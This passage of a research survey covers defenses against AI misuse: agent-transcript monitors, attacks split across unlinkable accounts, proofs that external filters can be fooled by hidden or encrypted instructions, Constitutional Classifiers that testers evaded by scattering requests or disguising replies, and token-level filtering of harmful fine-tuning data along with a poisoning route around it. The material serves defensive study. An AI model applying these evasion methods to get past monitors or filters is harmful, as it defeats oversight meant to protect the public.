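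Monitors did much better in a comparison by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The monitors were language models that read records of AI agents at work, including what the agent did in response to each message. A monitor's first alarm counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. The table shows the results for split-up tasks with at most 10 percent false alarms.

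| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks caught | Timely first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole record, judging what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole record, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that another model call extracts | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Nearly all of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. This matters because a gated defense has to decide when to act as well as whether to act. Judging the agent's actions also worked for prompt injection, where the monitor that did so separated attacks from harmless records almost perfectly, while the one that judged the tasks together barely distinguished them.

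The attacks in these tests were easier to detect than real ones would be. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tool outputs, and the benchmark has no attackers who adapt to the monitor. Many of the steps must have looked suspicious by themselves, because even a monitor given one message at a time caught 78.4 percent of the attacks.

Signals inside the model may also help a monitor that follows the conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of harmfulness changes during an attack and often stops matching the one found in single prompts. As the conversation continues, this representation also becomes easier to separate from that of harmless content. A steering gate trained only on single prompts could therefore miss an attack that a gate trained on conversations would catch.

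### Requests split over several accounts

A monitor that checks each conversation separately cannot detect harm that only becomes apparent when conversations are combined. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the operation into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

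Their own defense automates that step. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and the system groups requests from all accounts by the similarity of their embeddings. If the sum of a group's highest scores exceeds a threshold, a language model examines the requests together. In simulated traffic, this caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than judging each conversation separately, with almost no delay for 99 percent of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. *TwinGate* (2026), which also links requests in anonymous traffic, points out that defenses without memory also tend to flag legitimate work that takes many steps.

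Grouping by similarity cannot show who receives the answers. Three requests from three accounts may come from three strangers, or from one person who will combine the answers. If both cases look identical to the service, any defense must treat them the same way. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this observation to prove that no defense that rarely blocks harmless requests can keep ASR low against attackers who can use accounts the service cannot link and try again after being blocked.

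Sun and colleagues also tested ten defenses on 91 tasks, with a limit of 1 percent on wrongly blocked requests for the same functions. Every defense, including one that knew exactly what each request was for, either wrongly blocked more requests than allowed or failed to stop the attacks. Reading the text better would not help here. They recommend measures such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

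### Theoretical limits of filtering

The general argument about harmless parts is older. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write a harmful result w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where each part eᵢ is permissible and S is the structure that joins them. A filter that judges one part at a time can approve all of them. The attacker, however, has to know S. If the parts are single letters, knowing how to arrange them means already knowing the result, and the model has contributed nothing. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to assemble.

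A second argument concerns encoded replies. If a model can apply any reversible code that the user describes, then any harmless text could be the encoded form of a harmful one. If a reply also counts as harmful whenever its recipient can decode it into something harmful, a filter that sees only the reply and doesn't know the code must block every reply or none.

This conclusion assumes that any conceivable code is reason enough to forbid a reply, however unlikely the user is to have that code. A filter that also reads the prompt may encounter the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not apply to such filters, although harmless parts could still get past them. Their analysis also leaves out defenses that read a model's internal representations.

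A third argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves harmfully. The theorem is about computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones, but it suggests why checking model-written code is hard in general.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its results on the filter's limited computing time. Its construction encodes an encrypted message in a prompt's arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good words to use. Ordinary prompts also vary in these ways, and the encrypted message looks random, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The model can decrypt the message if it has time to work out the key.

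The key comes from a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. Its solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2ᵗ) by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra computers do not speed this up. Someone who knows them can take a shortcut. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 3 × 11 = 33, the exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16, which ten squarings would also give. In practice the primes are huge, and t can be set so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not.

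The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter cannot look inside the model. It also uses a model built to find and follow the hidden messages. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior is contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. Their proof shows that filters cannot protect every possible model, but it leaves open how well filters can protect the models that companies deploy.

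A similar result holds for filters on replies, even filters with more computing time than the model. The proof defines harm so that recognizing it requires solving a puzzle, and therefore has little bearing on replies whose harm an expert could see.

Another of their theorems is closer to gated defenses because it covers filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it. It builds on watermarks, hidden statistical marks that identify text written by a particular model. A hidden instruction can survive any kind of edit that a watermark can survive. Designers try to make watermarks withstand small edits, so a defense that changes only a few tokens would offer the least protection against instructions hidden this way.

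Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. Many gated defenses, however, use the model's internals. Token Highlighter and GTM use its gradients, and steering gates read its activations. The theorems leave open whether such defenses work.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version examined prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its reply. Two such attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attacker who hides the meaning of a text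 from a classifier may therefore get worse answers.

The new version uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then follows the reply as the model writes it. A disguised reply is easier to recognize next to the request that explains the disguise. But the classifier increased computation by half, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a linear probe.

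The probe computes a score from activations that the protected model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. It averages scores over 16 tokens in training and keeps a running average in use, so a single high-scoring token cannot raise an alarm by itself.

Training the probe poses a problem that semantic attacks share, because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. If the label is "harmful", a simple training method would teach the probe to suspect even a harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at token t by

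wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all scored positions j. A position with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with little penalty, as long as it recognizes the harm later. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize any position that looks harmful.

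If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange. The system then combines both scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

A false alarm by the probe uses some computing time but does not by itself block the user. The designers can therefore set the probe's threshold low, and it sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. A miss is more serious, because the larger classifier never checks that exchange.

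In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
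|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The savings are clear, but the results don't establish that adding the probe improved security. If the last version had been as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would have found 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be due to chance.

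The tests were still much harder than replaying old jailbreaks. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Experts outside the testing program found such methods against the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The low refusal rate also weakens the main argument for token-level intervention, which is that blocking interrupts too many harmless tasks. A classifier that flags one query in 2,000 interrupts few of them, at least in a field as narrow as weapons of mass destruction. It is not yet clear whether the same approach can be as precise for topics where harmful and legitimate requests are more alike.

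### Selecting tokens from training data

Selecting individual tokens has worked well when the harmful text was not written to evade selection. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. This can weaken the model's refusals, even when most of the examples are harmless. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TOSS, which removes individual tokens from this training instead of whole examples.

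In one study, fine-tuning pushed a model toward unsafe behavior most strongly in the first few tokens of its replies, where a refusal turns into agreement, but other effects were scattered through the text. Excluding the first five tokens of every reply from training made the model safer but worse at its tasks.

TOSS uses two reference models, one trained on harmful examples and one on useful examples. The score of token y is

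s = log P(y | harmful model) − log P(y | useful model),

with both probabilities conditional on the preceding text. If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the useful model gives it 0.02, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset together and excludes the top 10 percent from training.

The test dataset had about 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. A judge compared each resulting model with one trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50 percent means no difference. These are the results for Llama 3-8B:

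| What the method removes | Safety, HEx-PHI | Safety, Anthropic test | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 65.03% | 52.50% | 47.97% |
| Whole examples (SEAL) | 68.83% | 58.20% | 57.41% |
| Selected tokens (TOSS) | 87.54% | 88.82% | 68.37% |

TOSS and SEAL score the data differently, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that tokens are the better unit. Li and colleagues also used the TOSS scores to remove whole examples, which worked substantially worse than removing individual tokens. Removing the same share of tokens from every example also worked worse than ranking all tokens together, because harmful examples contain far more tokens that need to be removed. Top-k selection has the same weakness when it takes a fixed share of every prompt.

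Mistakes do less damage here than in a prompt, because an excluded token stays in the text as context for later tokens and the model just isn't trained to produce it. These tests also favored the selector because its harmful reference model was trained on the same kind of Anthropic test conversations as those in the dataset. Someone who planted harmful examples could try to word them so that both reference models assign them equal probability, which would bring their scores close to zero. The main experiments do not test this attack.
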